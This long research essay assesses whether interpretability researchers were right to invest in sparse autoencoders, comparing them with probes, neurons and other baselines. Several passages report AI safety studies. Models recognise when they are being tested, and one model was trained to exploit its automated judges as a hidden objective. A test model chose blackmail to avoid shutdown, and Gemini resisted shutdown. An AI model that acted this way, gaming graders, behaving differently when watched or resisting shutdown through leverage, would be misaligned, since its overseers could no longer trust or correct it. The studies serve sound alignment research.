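Anthropic used the same kind of comparison before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the team trained an autoencoder during the later stages of the model's training and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the latent whose activity rose most responded to fake or suspicious content. Latents for machine-generated text, fiction and AI safety also had top-ten increases on at least one such test. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the latents there could not have been reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested.

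The lists also contained a good deal of noise, such as latents for the ends of polite requests and for colons in data files. More importantly, a reader of the model's answers could have made the main discovery. On those same scenarios, the model remarked that it seemed to be in a test more than 80% of the time. The team also used a method that exaggerates the differences between two models' predictions for the next token:

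amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

When α was above zero, the model more often mentioned that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its answer. The latents added evidence that the model's internal recognition of tests had grown during training, and suggested which concepts were involved.

Steering was a separate step that did not depend on the dictionary. The researchers suppressed ten latents and four vectors computed from pairs of prompts. The vectors worked as well as the latents, as Google DeepMind's team later stressed. Suppressing any of the 14 reduced the model's remarks about tests. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, while suppressing ten random latents caused none. In longer simulated conversations, one latent and one prompt-based vector each increased several kinds of bad behaviour when suppressed.

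These effects were also limited. On a test about financial crimes, none of the interventions caused any misaligned actions. The four latents from the comparison only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that when Anthropic suppressed such directions in its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often but behaved barely any worse.

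In 2026 Anthropic also used latents for monitoring. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that looked for latents related to cheating, deception, awareness of tests and distress in samples of training conversations. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists other latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Linear probes have usually done better than latents at detecting concepts that are known in advance. Latents may be more convenient, since a dictionary provides detectors for many concepts without anyone having to collect examples of each one.

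Researchers still have to find the right latent among many similar ones. Anthropic gave an example in May 2026, from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognised the test and refused. Several latents seemed to be about desperation, but only one made the model use blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. They had identified it because it promoted later latents about acting on desperation, while the others led to latents about discussing it.

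The autoencoders that describe a whole turn of conversation at once are meant to shorten such searches by helping an investigator decide which parts of a long transcript to read. Anthropic tested them on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and reported that they still worked on turns 150 times longer than the average in their training data.

### A model with a hidden objective

In most of these checks, the investigators had a good idea of what might be wrong, but in March 2025 Anthropic published a test in which the investigators did not. Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with the automated judges used in its training, including exploiting their mistakes. Four teams that knew nothing about this then looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to explain it.

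Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internal activity and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Wang and colleagues write that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. This remains one of the most realistic successes for sparse autoencoders, because the investigators could not choose beforehand which concept to look for.

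However, the successful teams had several advantages, so their success does not show how much the dictionary helped. Semantic search of the training data was also a strong alternative in this game, and Marks had counted that result as evidence against the need for interpretability in general.

In Anthropic's 2026 test of natural language autoencoders, an investigator without the training data rarely found the model's hidden motivation using sparse autoencoders. This is evidence against using them to help outside auditors, who may not have that data.

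### Tracing a model's computations

A probe can show that a model represents something, but not how the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs to trace that use, and Peng and colleagues treat the results as their second main example of discovery. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. The researchers changed these latents to confirm that the model had planned the rhyme rather than choosing it at the end of the line.

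In another case, the model added 36 and 59. One group of latents represented a sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50, another represented a final digit of 5, and together they produced 95. A linear probe could check either explanation, but only after someone had thought of it. The latents also had to be specific, because a latent for animals in general would not have shown that the model was planning to write "rabbit".

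A later study, which Anthropic described in November 2025, used latents to choose between two explanations for a drop in accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of the study's two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The model might have failed to identify the right answer, or identified it and not given it.

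A latent for correct answers still fired more strongly on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model usually seemed to represent which answer was correct. But another latent, which fires when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative, was interfering with the attention heads that normally pick out the right option and pass it on. Suppressing this one latent raised accuracy to 93%.

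The explanation is incomplete. Suppressing a related latent for harmful content did not reliably restore the right answers, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic did not compare the refusal latent with a direction computed from labelled examples. Earlier research on other models had found that one such direction can control refusal, so this simpler method might well have restored the accuracy, but it would not have revealed that the refusal worked by disrupting attention. The researchers also found that the refusal latent interacted in a similar way with a latent for medical symptoms, which may help explain why the model avoids giving a diagnosis.

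### Removing a known bias without labels

In a well-known 2024 experiment, Marks and colleagues removed gender bias from a profession classifier. This success does not fit the pattern, because they already knew which concept they wanted to remove. In their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person reads the descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and switches off the unwanted ones.

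*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports the word-deletion result that weakened this success. The post describes deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a new classifier on a small model's first layer. The classifier was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% accurate on the combination of gender and profession where it did worst. On that second measure, SHIFT scored 76% with all 55 of its latents and 58.5% without the latents for the model's input layer, which mostly respond to individual words. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from removing gendered words in a more complicated way.

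The comparison somewhat favours deletion. When trained on layer 4, as in the original experiment, the new classifier had an overall accuracy of 86.5%. Deletion also works only if somebody can list the words that carry the unwanted information.

Later work suggests that switching off latents can reduce a bias without removing the underlying concept. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller switched off selected latents in Gemma 2 9B and weakened its stereotypes about race, gender and professions. The model recognised the demographic associations of names as well as before.

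Marks has proposed a harder and more important use for SHIFT. A model trained on human approval might learn to give its best estimate of the correct answer, or its prediction of what the human will believe. The two are usually the same, so it may be difficult to collect examples where they differ. If a dictionary had a latent for each, an investigator could switch off the unwanted one. No list of words could do this, so it is a much better test of SHIFT than gender.

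## Do the features that the method looks for exist?

Marks's harder use for SHIFT would work only if a model has one direction for the correct answer and another for what a human will believe. If the model doesn't store the two separately, no dictionary, however large, can supply a latent for each. Much of the investment in sparse autoencoders rested on a similar assumption, which researchers rarely stated. Lewis Smith, later the first author of Google DeepMind's March 2025 report, tried to state it in August 2024, two days after his team released Gemma Scope.

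### A weak claim and a strong one

In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Smith separates two claims that researchers often treated as one. The weak claim is that models represent some concepts as directions, and Smith thought there was already good evidence for it. The strong claim is that everything a model does consists of operations on such directions. Many researchers also assumed that a person could understand each direction on its own. If the strong claim and this assumption are both true, a long enough list of latents would completely describe the model. Enumerative safety requires such a list, but a researcher who uses a dictionary to look for clues needs only the weak claim.

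Smith gives the example of a program that repeats a step ten times and keeps count. The program relies on the counter, but nothing in the input or output corresponds to it. If a model had a latent for such a counter, someone reading the text that activated it might see no pattern.

His other main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may always move its knights correctly without storing the rule anywhere, because many small heuristics together produce legal moves. Even if researchers find a direction for each piece's position, they still have to explain how the program gets from those positions to a move. Similarly, finding a latent for Arabic doesn't show whether the model recognises the alphabet or the grammar.

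Later work found latents that behave somewhat like Smith's counter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. The changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. They more often stayed within a few directions for latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in. For latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, they mostly scattered, as expected when the copied word differs each time. Such a latent can still be a single direction in activation space, so the result does not refute the strong claim. But it does make it harder to predict from a latent's label what steering with it will do.

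In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and titled it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He found it more defensible to say that directions are the model's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, but he doubted that too.

### Features with more than one dimension

In the simplest version of the strong claim, each feature has one direction and one strength. In 2024 Joshua Engels and four colleagues described exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle and use it to calculate, for example, which day is two days after Monday.

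If Monday is day 0, the position of day k on an ideal circle is

(cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7))

To move forward two days, the model can rotate the point by about 103 degrees. A sparse autoencoder could learn seven latents, one for each day, and rebuild every point. But none of the seven would represent the order of the days, which the model needs for the sum. Hoang and colleagues cite work showing that dictionaries handle curved shapes either with a small group of latents that together cover the whole shape, or with many latents that each cover a small patch. In the second case, larger dictionaries could keep dividing the shape into smaller patches with no natural stopping point.

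Smith took the circle as evidence against independent one-dimensional features. He also noted that the hypothesis is hard to disprove because its defenders can always widen the definition of a feature.

### Goodfire's case for studying neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged a different part of the argument, the idea that superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues cited this neuron as a reason to use dictionaries in their 2023 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on his essay.

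The second example was a circuit that Cammarata himself found with Chris Olah in 2019. A car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car signal from that combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that spreads a signal over several neurons and later recovers it.

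Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with more recent improvements to its architecture. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99–100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car. Superposition predicts that these neurons would combine unrelated concepts. This is his best evidence, though it comes from image models.

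His main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he calls each side a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one job, though many also do closely related minor jobs. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

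The percentage depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a single job that grew, while a rater in 2023 might have seen three unrelated triggers. The percentage also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough guide and calls his essay a working hypothesis.

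His colleagues' companion paper gives firmer measurements. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They ran three kinds of test:

1. They kept only the 7.8% of expert neurons that were most strongly active on each token and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%.
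2. They traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped its firings by the role they played. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.
3. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and gave the description to another model. That model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

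Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports them. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about a password cracker and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", first for John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

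### Criticisms of the neuron results

The 95% figure, like the automated ratings of latents, comes from a comparison with random text, which rarely reveals when a description is too broad. The simulation test is harder to pass but covers only strong activations.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim of sparsity on 23 open models. For each one, this group measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest has 62 layers, so that is about 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude described a layer with fewer than 300 latents, though far less completely.

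The Goodfire model looks better by this standard, with 320 neurons per layer. However, Tigges and colleagues had not modified the expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%, but plans to do so with a labelling study.

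For safety, the choice of text matters at least as much. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers want to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary documents may be of limited help. It suggests testing them on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

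Other researchers objected mostly to the broader conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

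The case for superposition also never depended only on the cat and car example. GPT-2 Small has to distinguish far more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, regardless of how its neurons behave. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition in real language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Cammarata may therefore be right about the founding examples, but that would not show that language models store no more concepts than they have dimensions.

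### A theory of atomic features

In a comment on his essay, Smith noted that if a model has a definite set of features, as the strong claim holds, a dictionary that is large enough and well enough tuned should settle on them. In 2024 he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide some evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. All three had worked on HypotheSAEs, the method for generating hypotheses from text.

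They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of directions, called atoms, from one fixed set. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, a smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. So a best dictionary exists, but it may have far too many atoms for anyone to learn it.

Their main theorem covers dictionaries that are too small. A dictionary with m latents, trained with the right sparsity, will recover every atom whose frequency p satisfies

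p ≥ C × T(m)

T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee covers rarer atoms. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 256 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 16 times as many. In simulations, dictionaries did much better than the guarantee.

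The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

The third test concerned splitting. The theory predicts that a general latent that disappears as a dictionary grows should return once the dictionary has room for both it and its special cases. The table tracks the latent for words beginning with "a" in one of the models. For each of four more specific beginnings, it shows the share of words on which the latent fired.

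| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents had taken over most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest dictionary had both a latent for each beginning and a general one. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest, so the main cause was probably an overly strict limit on L0.

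Peng and colleagues also explain how ordinary features could produce the circles. If the strengths of several features vary together, the activations trace a curve even though each feature is a straight direction. They found small sets of latents that reproduced such shapes for dates and colours.

These results are the best evidence so far that dictionaries converge on something, but earlier work found a similar amount of agreement. Paulo and Belrose used the same similarity threshold and a stricter matching rule, and found that dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 30 to 42% of their latents. They took this as a sign of instability, while Peng and colleagues took similar figures from dictionaries trained on different data as a sign of a common core. Both interpretations can be right, because the theory predicts that only the common atoms will recur.

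Two larger gaps remain. First, an embedding model summarises a text, so it may need few counters or other working variables. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. Second, PCA does not control for the possibility that the common core comes from the text instead of the model. Heap and colleagues found that even dictionaries for random networks can produce latents that are easy to explain.

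### What each result would mean for the investment

If the atomic theory holds for language models, researchers in 2023–2025 were looking for something real but chose their settings badly. Peng and colleagues think that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude had too strong a sparsity penalty and therefore learned mixtures of atoms. Larger dictionaries with better settings would then be worth training. But dictionaries learn rare atoms last, and an auditor may care most about those. The theory also wouldn't reverse the detection results, since even a perfect dictionary gives a linear probe no new information.

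If Goodfire is right, much of the money spent on training dictionaries bought something that models already contained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen without labelled data usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Dictionaries achieved roughly the same results, but had to be trained first. Researchers could not have known this in 2023 from the neuron descriptions they had, although they could have checked the founding examples more carefully.

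The two theories are partly compatible. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, so atoms could be the directions that single neurons or small groups of neurons add. If Smith is right, neither list will ever be complete, and dictionaries are useful only as a rough tool for exploration. He left open whether that use justified their cost.

One experiment could do much to distinguish these views. Researchers would train dictionaries of many sizes on the residual stream of an open language model, with several seeds and carefully chosen sparsity, and keep the latents that recur across them. They would do the same for a copy of the model with random weights. If just as many latents recur in the copy, the recurring latents probably come from the text. If far more recur in the trained model, researchers would next test whether each latent's direction matches the output of one neuron,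 as Goodfire's view suggests, or a combination of many neurons' outputs.

The researchers would then describe the model's behaviour twice, once with recurring latents and once with the same number of neurons per token, and use each description to predict the effects of interventions. The prompts should include the unfamiliar kinds that testingthewaters lists, along with tasks such as choosing a chess move. If latents predict better, the dictionaries were worth building. If neurons predict equally well, the dictionaries were mostly unnecessary. If both predict well for facts but fail for chess, Smith's doubts about a complete list of features would look well founded.

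## Was it reasonable to explore first and validate later?

The later results against sparse autoencoders do not settle whether researchers were right to build them, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Each decision to commit further should be judged only by what researchers knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. They adopted the method in 2023, scaled it up in the first half of 2024, and then passed it on to many outside researchers and trainees. Adopting the method is much easier to defend than scaling it up or passing it on.

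### The case for starting

In 2023 the potential benefit of exploring sparse autoencoders was very large. Chris Olah wrote in a July 2024 Anthropic update that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem. Sparse autoencoders looked like a way around it, and if they had worked as hoped, almost everything else in interpretability would have become easier.

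There was also no obvious alternative to sparse autoencoders for finding concepts that nobody had specified. Linear probes and prompts require researchers to know what to look for, PCA and ICA directions had mostly been less interpretable than sparse autoencoder latents, and almost everyone had given up on interpreting single neurons.

A practical test in 2023 might also have been unfair. The first dictionaries for other people's models lost a lot of information, so a failure could have meant that the idea was wrong or only that the dictionary was poor. In 2025, Smith and colleagues still found it "extremely hard" to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Some of the most relevant tests were also impossible at the time. Nanda pointed out in his December 2025 talk that researchers could not study a model's awareness of being tested until models became good enough to show it.

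When Anthropic published its Claude dictionaries in May 2024, a reader defended the scale-up by arguing that outsiders could run many of the missing experiments themselves, but not the scaling experiment, which only a large company could do.

Finally, the correction came fairly soon. Less than 18 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Google DeepMind's team published results that counted against its own product and publicly explained its reasons. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for the team's later essay because "most people pivot quietly".

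### Warnings before and during the scale-up

Researchers had heard the main objections before they scaled the method up. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023, two months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. He had read Anthropic's early updates on dictionary learning and was hesitant to bet on it, because they didn't answer his objections to listing a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. He also suspected that people could do almost anything they wanted from interpretability more easily without it. He wrote that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a GPT deceiving people, it would probably have used ordinary prompting. The nearest case so far fits his guess fairly well. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team read Gemini's written reasoning and changed the prompt, and this explained why the model had resisted shutdown.

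Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in a comment on the essay. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because a breakthrough opens up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, adds that Segerie's conclusion holds only if interpretability fails in the vast majority of plausible futures, which is much harder to show than that it may well fail. Both replies give good reasons for some people to work on interpretability, but they don't help anyone decide how many people should work on one method or how long they should go on without a result.

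In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research gave a more specific warning when they debated Nanda in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt was sceptical but called the field a reasonable bet for some resources. He was happy to subsidise work that could not yet compete with other methods, as long as somebody eventually compared it with them, and he likened this to industrial policy. Nanda agreed that the field's work was not yet practically useful, but thought that a sense of promise, plus some feedback from reality, could justify pursuing an approach. The sceptics worried about work that had neither a clear argument for eventual usefulness nor steady improvement on some task.

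They therefore advised Nanda that his team and trainees should work on immediate uses or on the field's central hopes, and put less into work that "scales up mediocre-quality results to be more complicated or on bigger models". Work in the first half of 2024 focused largely on bigger models and better reconstruction.

One participant in the debate roughly anticipated the problem with reconstruction scores, estimating that an explanation of GPT-4 that captured less than 98% of its performance, measured from a very simple baseline, would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Nanda found this compelling but doubted that an explanation had to be so complete to be useful. Six months later, OpenAI's results for its GPT-4 dictionary showed a similar gap between a high score and a badly weakened model.

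On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on the method might do and gave a probability for each. The Manifold prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* records the list. He gave three of them a probability of at least 80%: people would find the latents understandable, strengthening hand-picked latents would change the model's behaviour, and the paper would contain some hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task. He gave each of the other seven 25% or less, including beating LoRA at fine-tuning and fixing a harmful behaviour in a way that could compete with simply filtering the training data.

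Casper published *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day Anthropic's paper came out. He judged that Anthropic's paper had done the first three things and none of the others, and he scored it at −0.74. The score is in effect the three successes minus the 3.74 he expected, so the paper fell only slightly short of his expectation. His more important complaint was that Anthropic had still not shown that its methods could compete with others on a practical task. He praised the paper's experiments but began to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the work better than safety did. In the discussion he accepted that a fair comparison would be hard, because a dictionary takes so much computing before anyone can use it, but he still thought one was needed.

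The Manifold question was whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. The standard was strict, because meeting it required five of the seven unlikely items, and Casper said two of those would not have been interpretability.

Not all the critics were sure the method would fail. Later in 2024 Nanda posted a public forecasting question on whether dictionaries would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. The forecast stood at 63%, and Casper thought it should be higher. Hendrycks, by contrast, called the eventual outcome "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. People could foresee that the method might fail, but informed people who had asked for tests still expected dictionaries to pass at least one. Believing in the method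 in 2024 therefore did not mean ignoring an obvious answer.

### Could a small comparison have come first?

The strongest argument against the bet is that researchers could have tested the method's usefulness early. Linear probes and prompts were available for comparison from the start. Small autoencoders were quick to train even in 2023, and probes are quicker still. Two researchers could have collected a few dozen labelled datasets and compared autoencoders with probes within months, before anyone trained an autoencoder for Claude or GPT-4.

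Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing from the designs of 2023 to those of 2024, which weakens the argument that early dictionaries were too poor to test. Testing a 2023 design would probably have produced much the same result about detection. The actual dictionaries of 2023 might still have produced a different result, since they were also smaller and came from weaker models.

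A bigger difficulty is that quick tests can mislead. The companies' own small comparisons in 2024 were mixed or mildly encouraging for dictionaries, and someone who knew only those results might have put more resources into the method. At least some of the apparent advantage came from weak baselines, so a useful early test would have required as much work on the baseline as on the dictionary.

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott also argued from the field's history, listing earlier techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. One was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Segerie had cited the same kind of result in 2023, so researchers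 had good reason to run such checks on dictionaries early. Anthropic did so on its one-layer model, but researchers did not run the test on much larger models until 2025.

The article goes too far in calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford gives several counterexamples. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new way of examining image models to find a better classifier, and research on how language models copy earlier text later led to better architectures. These successes improved AI models but did not make them easier to oversee. They are a reason to fund interpretability in general, but they don't help much in judging whether safety researchers should have trusted sparse autoencoders.

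### The value of an early test

An example with invented numbers shows when testing first pays. Suppose a field can spend C = 100 researcher-years on a new method. The chance that the method is useful is p = 0.3. If it is, the results are worth V = 400 researcher-years of ordinary work, and if not, they are worth nothing. Committing everything at once is then worth

pV − C = 0.3 × 400 − 100 = 20

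An early test costs K = 3 researcher-years, and the field goes ahead only if the method passes. A useful method passes with probability s and a useless one with probability f. Compared with committing at once, testing first gains

(1 − p)(1 − f)C − p(1 − s)(V − C) − K

The first term is the work saved when researchers drop a useless method because of the test, and the second is the benefit lost when they drop a useful one.

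With a fairly reliable test, where s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the gain is 56 − 18 − 3 = 35. If the test is run too early, when dictionaries are so poor that a useful method passes only 30% of the time and a useless one 10%, the gain is 63 − 63 − 3 = −3. A method that fails this early test still has a 25% chance of being useful, which is exactly the break-even point, so the field has spent resources on a test that should not change the decision.

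The table adds a plan in which the field spends 20 researcher-years on better dictionaries, runs the reliable test, and spends the other 80 only if the dictionaries pass. It also shows the results for a much larger possible payoff.

| Plan | Net value if V = 400 | Net value if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit all 100 years at once | 20 | 200 |
| Reliable test first | 55 | 199 |
| Premature test first | 17 | 71 |
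| 20 years of development, then a reliable test | 43 | 187 |

The argument for exploring first is strongest when the potential benefit is very large. Committing at once is then as good as any other plan, and acting on a premature test is disastrous. But by December 2023 Nanda himself was "fairly pessimistic" about enumerating all of a model's features, the hope with the largest potential benefit. If the benefit is more modest, the field does much better to develop the method for a while and then test it properly, which is close to what Greenblatt had asked for.

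Testing first with a reliable test also has an advantage when the baseline is fairly weak. Even if half of all useless methods passed, testing first would still gain 14. It has no advantage when exploration takes little effort. If the whole programme took 10 researcher-years instead of 100, and the payoff stayed at 400, testing first would lose about 21.

Exploration may now be starting to take less human effort. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how Claude, working alone, found a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010, turned it into an encoder and raised the score on an artificial benchmark by a few percentage points. Nobody had yet checked how well its improvements carried over to real language models. Easier exploration means less effort is lost on each failed idea, but it can also produce gains on proxy measures faster than people can test them.

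The example leaves out the possibility that a method can be good for one purpose and bad for another. A single failed detection test in 2023 might have led researchers to abandon a method that later proved useful for discovery. The sensible response to an early failure would therefore have been to shrink or redirect the work rather than end it.

### Did researchers choose the wrong tests?

Sam Marks welcomed the turn towards practical applications but saw "bad judgement" in the choice of tasks, because interpretability had little chance of an advantage on many of them. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he argues that standard machine learning is the better tool for any problem that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. Detecting harmful requests is close to such a problem, since people can recognise them and collect thousands of labelled examples.

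He prefers a different standard, set out in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. If researchers use an insight to solve a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, they have evidence that the insight is real. By this standard, a dictionary could do worse than other methods on every detection test and still prove useful by exposing one hidden objective that they missed. The distinction that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) draw between unknown and known concepts supports a similar conclusion.

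The argument is a sound guide to what dictionaries are good for, but it has two weaknesses as a defence of the field's decisions. First, Smith and colleagues chose to test harmful intent partly because they expected dictionaries to have an advantage there, so the method fell short of its own developers' prediction. Second, if detection was the wrong test, researchers could have run a better one sooner. Marks and his colleagues removed gender bias from a classifier without labels in early 2024, and researchers could have run a small version of the hidden-objective game at about the same time.

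### What else these researchers could have done

How much was lost by exploring first also depends on what people would otherwise have worked on. Segerie's list of neglected work in 2023 included technical research for AI regulation, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, adversarial training and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. As evidence of an imbalance, he reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at the ARENA course in June 2023 were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons.

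These figures show what beginners wanted to do, not how much one more person would have achieved in another area. Segerie was also less confident that senior researchers were too concentrated in interpretability. The figures predate the boom, and newcomers already preferred interpretability then, so sparse autoencoders probably drew many of them away from other interpretability projects rather than from work on regulation.

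For those people, the closest alternatives were probes, steering vectors and tests of whether investigators can find hidden flaws. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop that studies patterns across many neurons at once. The best evidence that these simpler tools got too little attention is that Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well an ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent. They thought companies could already use such probes in many ways to monitor their models at low cost. Since specialists were learning this in 2025 from a baseline meant for comparison with another method, too few people had probably been trying probes.

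Some of the work remained useful after researchers moved on. Nanda says interpretability researchers bring three strengths to other safety problems: they can work with a model's internals, they know how to investigate the causes of its behaviour in depth, and they have seen many of the ways such investigations go wrong. Some techniques also carried over. According to agarriga, Marks found a way to study circuits with imperfect dictionaries by treating the reconstruction error as its own component, and Anthropic used this in its attribution graphs. Lee Sharkey's group gave up on sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons and developed a related method that splits up a model's weights instead of its activations.

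In the invented example, suppose a failed programme leaves behind skills and tools worth 30 researcher-years. Committing at once is then worth 41 instead of 20, and testing first is worth 59 instead of 55, so the advantage of testing first falls from 35 to 18. This calculation overstates the value of committing at once, because someone who had spent 2024 comparing probes on safety tasks would have learned many of the same skills and also produced results that people could use.

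### One team's choice and everyone's

A method can be a good choice for the first team that works on it and a poor choice for the fifth. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of being sound, and that if it is, each team that works on it has an independent 50% chance of making it useful. One team has a 15% chance of success. With four teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 28.1%, and a fifth team raises this only to 29.1%. If the fifth team instead chose a different method with a 10% chance of being sound, it would have a 5% chance of success, about five times what it would add by joining the others.

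Real teams share results and can divide the work, so additional teams are more useful than this suggests. In 2024, though, much of their effort overlapped. Google DeepMind and OpenAI together designed three encoders to improve largely the same trade-off, and three companies separately showed that large dictionaries contained understandable latents. Each team could defend its own project as promising, but none was responsible for asking whether the field needed all of them.

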